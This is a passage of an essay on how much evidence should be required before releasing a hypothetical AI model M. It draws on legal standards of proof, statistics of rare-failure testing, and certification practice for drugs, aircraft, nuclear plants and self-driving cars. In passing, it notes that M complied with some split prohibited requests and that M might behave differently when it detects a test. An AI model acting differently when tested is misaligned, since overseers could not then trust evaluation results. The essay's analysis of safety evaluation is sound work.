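Laudan doubts that most people have a specific probability to report. Someone who has bought 900 of the 1,000 tickets in a raffle can say he is 90% sure of winning. But after several days of testimony, a juror may firmly believe the defendant is guilty and still have no idea whether she is 75%, 85% or 95% sure. Laudan points out that nearly all physicists think general relativity is probably true, but he expects most would shrug if asked whether its probability was above 95%. He doesn't think it helps to ask jurors what odds they would accept in a bet, because a person who has no probability to report won't know how to bet either.

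How precisely an evaluator must know her own confidence depends on the threshold. If she can only place it between 70% and 90%, she still knows it is above 50%. But if the threshold is 99%, she has to distinguish 98% from 99.5%, and I know of no reason to think people can do this by examining how sure they feel.

Even an evaluator with an exact figure needs a starting probability, or "prior". Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the prior with the evidence. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

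Laudan thinks this makes a probability useless as a standard. He cites computer models of typical trials by Robert Causey and others. These suggest that jurors who start with different priors generally don't end up agreeing, and that practically no conceivable evidence can move a very low prior for guilt to around 90%. He says a juror who takes the presumption of innocence seriously and begins 95% sure of innocence could hardly ever become 90% or 95% sure of guilt.

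The second of these claims is easy to check. A juror who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19 on guilt. To reach 95%, she needs odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence must be 19 × 19 = 361 times likelier if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent (171 times for 90%). That is demanding but achievable. Three independent pieces of evidence, each about seven times likelier under guilt, would be enough. A trace at the scene that certainly matches the culprit and would match only one innocent person in 1,000 would also be enough. The juror must check that the pieces are independent, since two witnesses who talked beforehand may provide little more evidence than one.

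So Laudan overstates how hard it is to move a sceptical juror, but he is right that jurors can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is 361 times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. A juror who started at a 50% probability of guilt ends up at 99.7%, one who started at 5% reaches 95%, and one who started at 0.1% reaches only 27%. More evidence would eventually bring them together, but a trial may not supply it.

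In his later blog post, Laudan himself argues that the presumption of innocence isn't about how likely it is that the defendant did it, which leaves the choice of 5% as a starting point unexplained. Jurors can't make themselves believe something without evidence, and they are asked to decide only whether the prosecution has proved the defendant guilty, not whether he is innocent. On this view, the presumption requires jurors to ignore the fact that the authorities chose to put this person on trial, and to acknowledge that they haven't yet seen any proof.

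The default in an AI safety case is easy to misread in the same way. An evaluator can treat M as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise without giving its safety a low prior, such as 5%. She can think from the outset that M is 80% likely to be safe enough and still refuse to sign because her threshold is 99%. To reach it, she needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely if M is safe enough as if it isn't. A colleague who starts at 20% needs evidence that is 396 times as likely. If both see the same test results, one may be ready to sign long before the other, and the formula doesn't determine which prior was right.

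### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners

In some cases, a probability above the threshold seems not to be enough, even if the evaluators agree on a prior. In a famous example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in an exercise yard attack a guard, and the other takes no part. Security footage shows this but is too poor to identify anyone. A prosecutor charges one of the 100 with no other evidence, so the probability that he is guilty is 99%.

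As with Buchak's stolen phone, most people think a court should not convict on the figure alone, though they might well accept a less reliable eyewitness. If the court convicted him, it could convict all 100 on the same ground, knowing one of them was innocent. Philosophers call this the proof paradox. They have proposed several explanations of what the figure lacks, and each can be applied to evidence that evaluators of AI systems will often have, namely that nearly all earlier models in the same family were safe.

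David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), argue that statistical evidence lacks sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you would probably not have held it had it been false. If the prisoner had been innocent, the footage would have looked the same and the court would still have convicted him, whereas an eyewitness would probably not have picked him out. Their concern is practical, since a prisoner who knows that courts convict on such footage gains nothing by staying out of the attack.

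The record of M's predecessors also fails this test, because it would be the same if M were dangerous. The argument about incentives applies here too. If a regulator approves M because its predecessors were safe, the developer gets its approval whether or not it took any care over M.

In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), Martin Smith says that evidence gives a claim "normic support" when it would be abnormal for the claim to be false despite the evidence, meaning that its being false would require more explanation than its being true. If an honest-seeming eyewitness turns out to be wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a grudge. But if the charged prisoner turns out to be the innocent one, there is nothing to explain, because one of the 100 had to be innocent.

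On Smith's view, it matters *why* the earlier models were safe. If the evaluators know only that 19 out of 20 were, M could be another exception, and its failure would need no further explanation. If they know that M uses the same safeguards, and know how those safeguards stopped the earlier models from complying, a failure would be surprising and they would want to know what had changed. But a new AI model has often been trained differently and can do more than the old one. Those differences would readily explain a failure, so it wouldn't be very abnormal. The family record may therefore give less normic support than it first seems to.

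For Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), a criminal verdict requires knowledge. To know that a defendant is guilty, a court has to rule out the relevant ways in which he might be innocent, and when the evidence is a statistic about a group, one of these is that he is the exception. The footage does nothing to rule it out. Evaluators who have only the family record likewise can't rule out that M is the exception, so they don't know that M is safe. (Moss thinks that people can have knowledge of probabilities, so they may know that M is *probably* safe.)

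Knowledge seems to me the least useful of these as a rule for signing. Nobody can know something false, so if M turns out to be dangerous, the evaluators never knew it was safe. But they couldn't have discovered this when they signed by examining their own state of mind. They can, however, check whether they have ruled out particular ways in which M might be the exception, and they don't need the word "knowledge" to do that.

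Evaluators can still use the family record as a source for a prior because, unlike a criminal court, they may act on general statistics. But the paradox gives them a reason not to approve M on the record alone, since the record involves no examination of M.

A developer's track record also doesn't support a very high probability of safety. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask how far to trust a product when the method that produced it has always worked before. If you start out ignorant of how often the method works, and it has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models that is 6/7, or about 86%. To reach 99%, a developer would need 98 safe models in a row. Littlewood and Strigini regard even this as optimistic, because it assumes that the new product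 is similar to the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The problem is surely no easier for language models.

### What 3,000 refusals show

Tests of M itself are sensitive in a way that the family record isn't. If M complied with 1 prohibited request in 100, its chance of refusing 3,000 in a row would be less than one in a trillion.

The 3,000 requests in M's first test come from a standard calculation. Suppose that M complies with exactly 1 prohibited request in 1,000. It then refuses any one request with probability 0.999, and n independent requests in a row with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. As n grows this chance shrinks, and once it is below 5%, statisticians say that a clean result shows the rate to be below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, give the general formula,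 which with C for the confidence level and f for the failure rate is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − f)

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher with 95% confidence requires 2,995 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million requires about 3 million. At this confidence level, the number of trials is approximately 3 divided by the rate.

The test can also fail a model that should pass. A model that complies with 1 request in 10,000, ten times better than the developer needs, has a 26% chance of complying at least once in 3,000 requests. If the evaluators instead used 4,750 requests and allowed the model to comply once, this model would pass about 92% of the time, and a model right at the limit would pass less than 5% of the time.

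Here, "95% confidence" is the probability that the test would catch a model at the limit. M's evaluators use the phrase differently in their confidence rule, to mean a 95% probability that the claim about M is true. To get from the statistical figure to the probability that M is safe enough, you need a prior.

The gap can be large. Suppose an evaluator thinks that M complies with either 1.1 requests in 1,000, slightly over the limit, or 1 in 10,000, and gives the higher rate a probability of 90%. After 3,000 refusals in a row, she should still think there is a 31% chance that M is over the limit. If she had started at 10%, she would end at about 0.5%. If she had to be 95% sure that M was within the limit before signing, she would sign only in the second case, even though the test and its statistical confidence were the same in both.

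Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who published Laudan's post on her blog, would say the prior is the wrong thing to look for. In the discussion there, she argued that a verdict should depend on how well the trial has probed the claim of guilt, which she distinguished from how probable guilt is. A statistical confidence level fits her idea quite well, since it describes how good a test was at exposing failure, and an outsider can check it. But people deciding whether to release M want to know whether it is safe, and the cost-based threshold requires a probability. If they use a confidence level as that probability, they have assumed a prior without saying so.

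### Rare failures

If users send M a million prohibited requests in a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means a thousand harmful answers. For the worst requests, even one may be too many, so it is natural to want a much lower rate. An older literature on software, mostly about aircraft, deals with such low rates.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test software whose chance of failing must be 1 in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Observing that failure would take over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, the estimate would be very poor because it would rest on a single failure.

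They also considered whether repairing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement would be faster. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Language models can be tested faster than flight-control software. Butler and Finelli allow that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. In their example, testing a system that gets one input a month would take 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Developers can run many copies of M at once and don't have to wait for users to send anything, so three million requests needn't take very long. It is harder to find three million prohibited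 requests that are independent of one another and resemble what people will really ask, and then to judge three million answers. If the grader overlooks half of the harmful answers at random, the developer needs about twice as many requests, but no number of requests will be enough if the grader never recognises a certain kind of harmful answer.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli, but with Bayesian methods. Suppose you know only that a program has run for some length of time without failing. Under their way of representing ignorance, there is an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again before it fails. You would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before you could give even odds to a billion more. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 refusals and with no other knowledge, the chance that M will refuse all of the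 next million prohibited requests is about 0.3%.

Evaluators have other knowledge, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong it would have to be. Suppose a program needs an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and it has been tested for a thousand hours without one. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes that the program meets the requirement must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The conclusion therefore comes almost entirely from the observer's prior belief.

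Such a prior needs a good scientific basis, and the history of safety engineering gives reason for caution. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant to show how wrong a careful assessment can be when it is made before operation.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, showing that they are better would take the same fleet about 5 billion miles and 225 years, with only a 50% chance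 of detecting the difference. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

The required mileage also depends heavily on the standard of evidence, as opposed to the risk threshold. The car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the 275 million miles would drop to about 64 million for the same target death rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to learn something about the injury rate. Testing works for common failures, but Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers of self-driving cars cannot establish safety through test driving alone.

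### If the claim is false, how bad could it be?

A probability that M is below the risk threshold leaves out how M behaves if it is above the threshold. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out what follows if you know nothing about that behavior. They had come across an informal argument in safety assessments that sounds very cautious. An assessor who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses claims only that it fails less than once in 1,000, and then treats that weaker claim as certain.

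To see whether it is, suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure probability is no higher than y, and tells us nothing more. We want to know how likely the system is to fail the next time someone uses it. To be safe, we assume the worst that fits with what he has said. In the part of his belief where the claim is true, the failure probability is as high as it can be, which is y. In the part where the claim is false, the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use is then:

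(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the assessor above, x is 0.01 and y is 0.00001, so the result is just over 0.01. He is entitled to claim about 1 in 100, ten times worse than the claim he thought was cautious.

The doubt x and the rate y play the same role in this formula, but in practice x is usually far larger. To support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. M's evaluators, who sign at 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000, can support a failure probability of about 5.1%, or roughly 1 in 20. Lowering the 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would hardly help, because their 5% doubt would keep the result at about 5%.

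This is too pessimistic, as Bishop and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody thinks that M might comply with every prohibited request, and a handful of tests would rule that out. Once a system has worked without failure for a while, the worst remaining possibility is that it fails at a rate low enough to have escaped notice. They calculated that an expert who is 95% confident in a failure rate below 1 in 2,000 can at first support a bound of only 1 in 20. After 50 uses without a failure, the bound improves to about 1 in 1,140, and after 1,000 it is very close to 1 in 2,000.

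However, the evaluator can never do better than 1 in 2,000, no matter how long the system runs without a failure, because he has not said how his belief is spread below that figure. To get past this limit, he can state a second belief about a lower rate, but people are known to be bad at putting numbers on very improbable events. Alternatively, he can give some probability to the system having no faults at all. If he gives that a 50% chance and has 99% confidence in his original claim, 1,000 uses without a failure would support a figure of about 1 in 5,300.

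Bishop and colleagues think experts may find the second way more natural, and this seems right for a small, simple program whose designers have mathematically checked parts of it. I can't see how it would work for M, because M is a general-purpose assistant that takes in any text, and its evaluators have already found an attack that sometimes works.

### Judgment inside the criterion

Priors still matter if the test becomes a stated criterion with no mention of probability. Suppose the developer may sign once M refuses 3,000 requests. Anyone can count the refusals, and nobody has to report how sure they feel, but someone had to decide that 3,000 were enough. As the earlier example showed, the same 3,000 refusals leave evaluators with much more doubt if they had good reason beforehand to think M was probably unsafe. Whoever sets the same number for every model is in effect making one judgment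 about priors for all of them.

They have also judged that the trials are independent and represent real use. Bishop and colleagues state both assumptions. In their standard example, 4,602 uses without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, but only if each test case is as likely to be selected as it would be in operation and whoever checks the results never misses a failure. They add that an assessor who isn't certain of these assumptions should be less confident in the claim, and that it is hard to say by how much.

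It is doubtful that M's refusals are independent. Suppose the catalogue contains only 100 distinct requests, each in 30 wordings, and M responds the same way to every wording of a request. The 3,000 refusals would then be equivalent to only 100 independent trials, though an auditor could not tell this by counting refusals. They would show with 95% confidence only that M complies with fewer than about 1 in 34 requests.

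It is even less clear that the catalogue represents what users will send. The outside body drew its 3,000 requests at random from the catalogue, so the result applies only to the catalogue. Users may ask for other things, and they will change their methods once they learn which ones work. M may also behave differently when it detects a test, in which case even requests that matched real use would give a wrong result.

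M's overall compliance rate can depend heavily on how often users split prohibited requests. M complied with 2 of the evaluator's 40 split requests, or 5%. At that rate, if M refuses everything else, its overall rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 when more than 2% of real prohibited requests are split. With only 40 attempts, the true compliance rate for split requests could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, so the share that would put M over the limit could be as low as 0.6% or as high as 16%. The evaluators could narrow this range by making more split requests, but they could not learn from further catalogue requests how often users will split theirs.

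## How do medicine, aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars decide?

Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors have relied on both evaluators' judgment and stated criteria for decades. They differ in what an applicant must produce, who judges it, and what happens when that judgment conflicts with the criteria. Self-driving cars raise the same issues, and companies and regulators have already allowed these AI systems onto public roads.

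### Drugs: controlled trials instead of doctors' impressions

From 1938, a US manufacturer had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but only had to show that the drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required manufacturers to show that the drug works. They must do this with "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

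The FDA's 1970 regulations explained what such an investigation involves and excluded isolated case reports as evidence. Researchers must write a protocol that states the study's objective and how they will select patients, assign them to groups and reduce bias. They must compare the drug with a control, which can be no treatment, a placebo, another effective treatment or, in some circumstances, the known course of the disease in earlier patients.

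Congress also applied the new rule to drugs already on sale. Expert panels reviewed about 16,500 claims that manufacturers had made for some 4,000 of these drugs, and found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. The U.S. Supreme Court reported these figures in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). They show how far doctors' confidence had exceeded the evidence, though they don't show that the other drugs were useless, since an unsupported claim can be true.

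Panalba, Upjohn's combination of two antibiotics, was one of the drugs that failed. One of the two antibiotics often caused rashes and liver problems. Upjohn said that 23,000 American doctors regularly prescribed its Panalba products and that patients had received more than 750 million doses since 1957. Thirty specialists unanimously judged the combinations ineffective. Upjohn replied with 54 documents, many of them testimonials. The FDA could identify only three partially controlled studies among them. In *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch*, Chief Judge Phillips (1970) held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence on their own.

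Agreement among thousands of doctors was not necessarily better evidence than a handful of studies. Phillips quoted the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who warned that in medicine "there is no magical safety in numbers". The doctors' opinions were not independent of one another, or of the manufacturers. Congress had heard that drug companies spent $5,000 a year per doctor on sales visits, samples and other promotion. A doctor who sees patients recover also can't easily tell whether they would have recovered anyway.

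The Supreme Court agreed three years later. Its case concerned Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour, whose maker had sent the reviewers a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The Court wrote that doctors' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". It also rejected the company's argument that a drug was exempt from the requirement if experts generally recognised it as effective, because that recognition also had to be based on substantial evidence.

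Even so, the Court thought that some cases would require judgment as well as criteria. Anyone can check whether a study summarizes its statistical methods, but the regulations also required "adequate assurance" that the patients were "suitable", and the Court noted that such words are hard to define precisely. The FDA could refuse a hearing if a company's studies plainly failed a precise requirement, but perhaps not if they arguably failed a vague one. The justices disagreed about the Lutrexin studies, and a majority gave the company its hearing.

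The statute also leaves room for judgment once the investigations exist. The test is then whether qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from them that the drug works. The word "could" means the experts need not be unanimous. In the lower-court decision on Lutrexin, *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit explained that Congress had rejected "preponderant evidence" in favour of a milder test, a responsible body of qualified opinion. Medicine therefore uses a stated criterion to decide which evidence experts may rely on, and then relies on their judgment of that evidence. A drug fails if it has no controlled trials, however many people are confident in it, or if its trials persuade no responsible expert.

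### One trial or two?

The FDA long read "investigations" in the statute as requiring at least two trials, although the statute never specified a number. In 1997 Congress expressly allowed it to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results from related drugs or research on how the drug works. In February 2026 two of the agency's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that this would become the default.

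Part of the case for two trials is that they make a false positive less likely. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one well-run trial, its chance of appearing to work in two independent trials is 1 in 1,600. But Prasad and Makary argue, in passages quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, that repetition is no protection if the trials are badly designed. If both measure the wrong outcome, or both compare the drug with a poor alternative, they will be wrong in the same way. Deva Puranam, an industry adviser quoted in the same article, objects that with one trial, regulators may mistake an outlier for a breakthrough. Both points are sound, because a second trial protects against chance and mistakes peculiar to the first, while better design protects against mistakes the two would share.

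The agency's later position is less definite than the announcement. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft guidance published in June, explains how a company can rely on one rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) describes two ways to do this. A company can combine one trial with strong confirmatory evidence from elsewhere, or a "highly persuasive" trial with evidence from early research. A highly persuasive trial has a stringent level of statistical significance, consistent results across groups, little missing data and an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival.

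Lawyers disagree about the draft. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the old exception as becoming the default, whereas Mondaq says the draft offers a routine route to approval but does not explicitly endorse a one-trial default. In July, after Prasad and Makary had left the FDA, its acting head said two of their earlier journal articles were not statements of policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. The article on single trials was not one of the two. The FDA labels the guidance a draft, not for implementation.

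Practice had changed well before the announcement. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. So when a stated criterion depends on how officials interpret the law, they can relax it considerably without a change in the law.

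These requirements concern whether a drug works. Congress did not write an equally specific rule for safety, and the FDA decides whether a drug is safe enough by weighing its benefits against its risks. The FDA says that a riskier drug may need both a larger benefit and more certainty about it, which is the same reasoning as setting a threshold by the consequences of error. This matters to anyone who uses drug trials as a model for AI safety, because the strict requirements are for showing that a benefit exists, while Model M's developer has to show that harmful answers are rare.

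### Aircraft software: 71 objectives

Makers of airliner software follow a much longer list. DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American aviation body RTCA, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level B has 69, level C has 62, level D has 26, and level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none. At level A, someone independent of the person who did the work must check 30 of the 71 objectives. Aviation authorities accept the standard as one way to comply with their rules, and their staff or authorised specialists review the evidence.

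Many of the objectives require developers to show that every requirement leads to some code, that every piece of code comes from a requirement, and that tests based on the requirements exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose a program deploys an engine's thrust reverser only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. To show that each condition affects the result by itself, the tests at level A must include a case where both conditions hold and the reverser deploys, and two cases where a different condition fails each time and the reverser stays shut.

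A developer who meets all this has good evidence that the software does what its requirements specify and very little else, but no figure for how often it will fail. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and Butler and Finelli calculated that testing could not establish failure rates as low as airliners need.

Critics have long asked whether meeting the objectives is evidence that software is safe or only that it was developed carefully. John McDermid, a British software safety researcher, argued in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001) that standards of this kind require more work on more critical software without good data showing that the extra work makes it correspondingly safer. John Rushby, an American computer scientist, wrote in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011) that the approach has worked well in practice, but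 that nobody knows quite why. Michael Holloway of NASA tried to explain why by reconstructing the argument that the DO-178C committee must have had in mind when it chose the objectives.

The good record is evidence for the whole practice, which includes experienced engineers, cautious designs and slow change. Without one of those, meeting the objectives may not be enough. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, and the hazard assessment had underestimated what would happen if the system activated when it shouldn't. Under DO-178C, the safety requirements come from that earlier assessment, so a developer could meet every software objective and still deliver a dangerous function.

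For this reason, American law lets the certifier's judgment override the list. Even if an aircraft meets the detailed standards, the Federal Aviation Administration must also find that no feature makes it unsafe for its category. The agency can write special conditions for designs too new for the existing rules to cover. It can also approve a design that misses a requirement if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. But officials can use these powers only on problems they notice, and they did not notice this one before the first crash.

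The list would work poorly for Model M. A language model's program consists largely of the same arithmetic repeated many times, so a few prompts would run nearly all of the code. What M has learned is stored in its numerical weights, and no engineer wrote a requirement for any individual weight.

### Nuclear power: two separate lines of support

In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear reactor must write a safety case, which argues that the reactor is safe, and keep it up to date. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation decide whether the case is adequate. Published principles guide the inspectors, but meeting them doesn't guarantee permission. The company must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting a minimum standard isn't enough if it could reasonably do more.

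For software that protects a reactor, the inspectors expect two lines of support. The first, which the regulator calls "production excellence", covers whether the supplier followed current standards, had a good quality system and tested the software comprehensively. The second is "independent confidence-building measures", in which people who had no part in building the software examine the finished product. They may analyse the code mathematically, review the supplier's tests and run their own statistical tests.

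Production excellence is close to what an aircraft developer would show under DO-178C. The independent measures exist because a good process can still produce a bad program. Despite the word "confidence" in their name, these measures are evidence that someone has to produce, and a team's certainty doesn't count. If inspectors find a weakness in the production process, the company must add measures aimed at that weakness, so a disagreement usually leads to more work on a specific problem.

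This approach grew out of Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that started up in 1995 and was the first in Britain to rely on software for its main protection system. The software detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down. Independent analysts checked the code against its specification and confirmed that the installed program matched the code they had checked. Testers also ran the system through simulated reactor faults, chosen to represent the demands it might meet in service, and compared its responses with the correct ones.

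A protection system suits this kind of test unusually well because it has one job, it rarely has to act, and each demand on it is short and separate from the last. A test team can run the few thousand demands required in Bishop and colleagues' example. The result is reliable only if the simulated faults are well chosen, but physicists understand what can go wrong in a reactor far better than anyone understands what users will type into M.

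Sizewell B's designers also avoided relying on software alone. They included a second protection system that uses none, so they could make a much weaker claim for the program than for the plant. The regulator took the same view of a later French design, the EPR. In 2009 British inspectors objected that its computerised control and safety systems were too closely connected, although regulators elsewhere had allowed construction to begin. The designers added a safety system without computers for the British version. The inspectors had objected without showing that the original would fail, because the burden was on the designers to show that it would work, and the inspectors judged that they had not.

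### Self-driving cars: a safety case for an AI system

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for Model M, because their makers use machine learning to handle situations that nobody can list in full. No US federal agency approves them before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and some states, notably California, require permits.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, specifies what a company's safety case must address. It includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes, such as assuming that a test set resembles real roads, and the company must either address each mandatory item or explain why it does not apply. An assessor independent of the developers checks the result. The standard does not set a minimum level of safety for the car or a required number of test miles. The company must also define measurements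 that would show, after release, whether an assumption in its safety case is false. For example, a company that assumed its cars would detect pedestrians at a certain distance would have to keep measuring that distance.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published how it decides on a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria, including predicted collision risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests and compliance with traffic rules. Staff report on all twelve, and senior managers then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The paper explains what each criterion is meant to capture but doesn't give Waymo's numerical targets. Outsiders can therefore check that the criteria are sensible, but not whether a particular release met them.

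In one of Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, Scanlon and colleagues (2022) reconstructed 16 real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, and put the company's software in the place of the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 12 of the crashes, while a model of an ideal human driver, who is never drunk and never looks away, avoided 10. An outsider can understand and criticise this comparison, though a difference of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence that the software is better than the model.

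Data from driving after release provided much stronger evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took the human rates from police and mileage records for similar roads and adjusted them for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

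Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's driverless cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers do. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found two claims for bodily injury, where they would have expected about 26 from human drivers. Claims depend on who was liable, so this comparison is less affected by other drivers running into Waymo's cars.

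Both studies have authors who work for Waymo, and neither is a controlled experiment. Waymo's cars are also newer and better maintained than many of the human drivers' cars. But effects this large would be hard to explain by those differences alone. The studies provide little evidence about deaths yet, since by Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of what a company would need even with no deaths. The miles also span many software versions, so they are better evidence about the current one if Waymo carefully checks what each update changes.

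A good crash record is also not enough to show that a car is safe. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. This is illegal because a child may be crossing. A car can do it many times before it hits anyone, so a regulator who looked only at injuries would have had no reason to act.

California has also suspended the permits of a company that had met the conditions for them but then lost the authorities' trust. In August 2023 the state allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Within weeks the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe on public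 roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

Britain and the European Union have chosen to require approval before self-driving cars are used. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. It must write a statement of safety principles that aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher threshold than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or asleep, but it doesn't set the standard of evidence for showing that a car meets it.

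The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles cover evidence in more detail. A manufacturer must submit its safety concept and its system for managing safety, and national authorities or their technical specialists audit both. They also test the vehicle on tracks and roads, check whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible, and receive reports after release. The rules include an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, so in practice the authorities have to rely on the other evidence.

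### Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

A safety argument can look complete and still be worthless. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed less than two years earlier, was meant to find dangers like this one but missed it.

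*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, described how the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was produced. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the case, a team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE handed over the work with 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to its customer. The ministry's team did not check the work properly, and QinetiQ approved it without reading it carefully enough.

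The ministry had a safety case, an independent adviser and a signature, but nobody seriously tried to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous. Staff were confident because of its flying record, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

Nancy Leveson, an American expert on system safety, thinks this is a weakness of the method and not only of the people. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that someone told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She says engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does. She also found very little evidence that industries with safety cases have fewer accidents than others.

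She has contrasted this with SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. To certify a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts about the boat that others can verify by observation, measurement or test. An engineer's assurance that a weld is sound doesn't count. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified one since.

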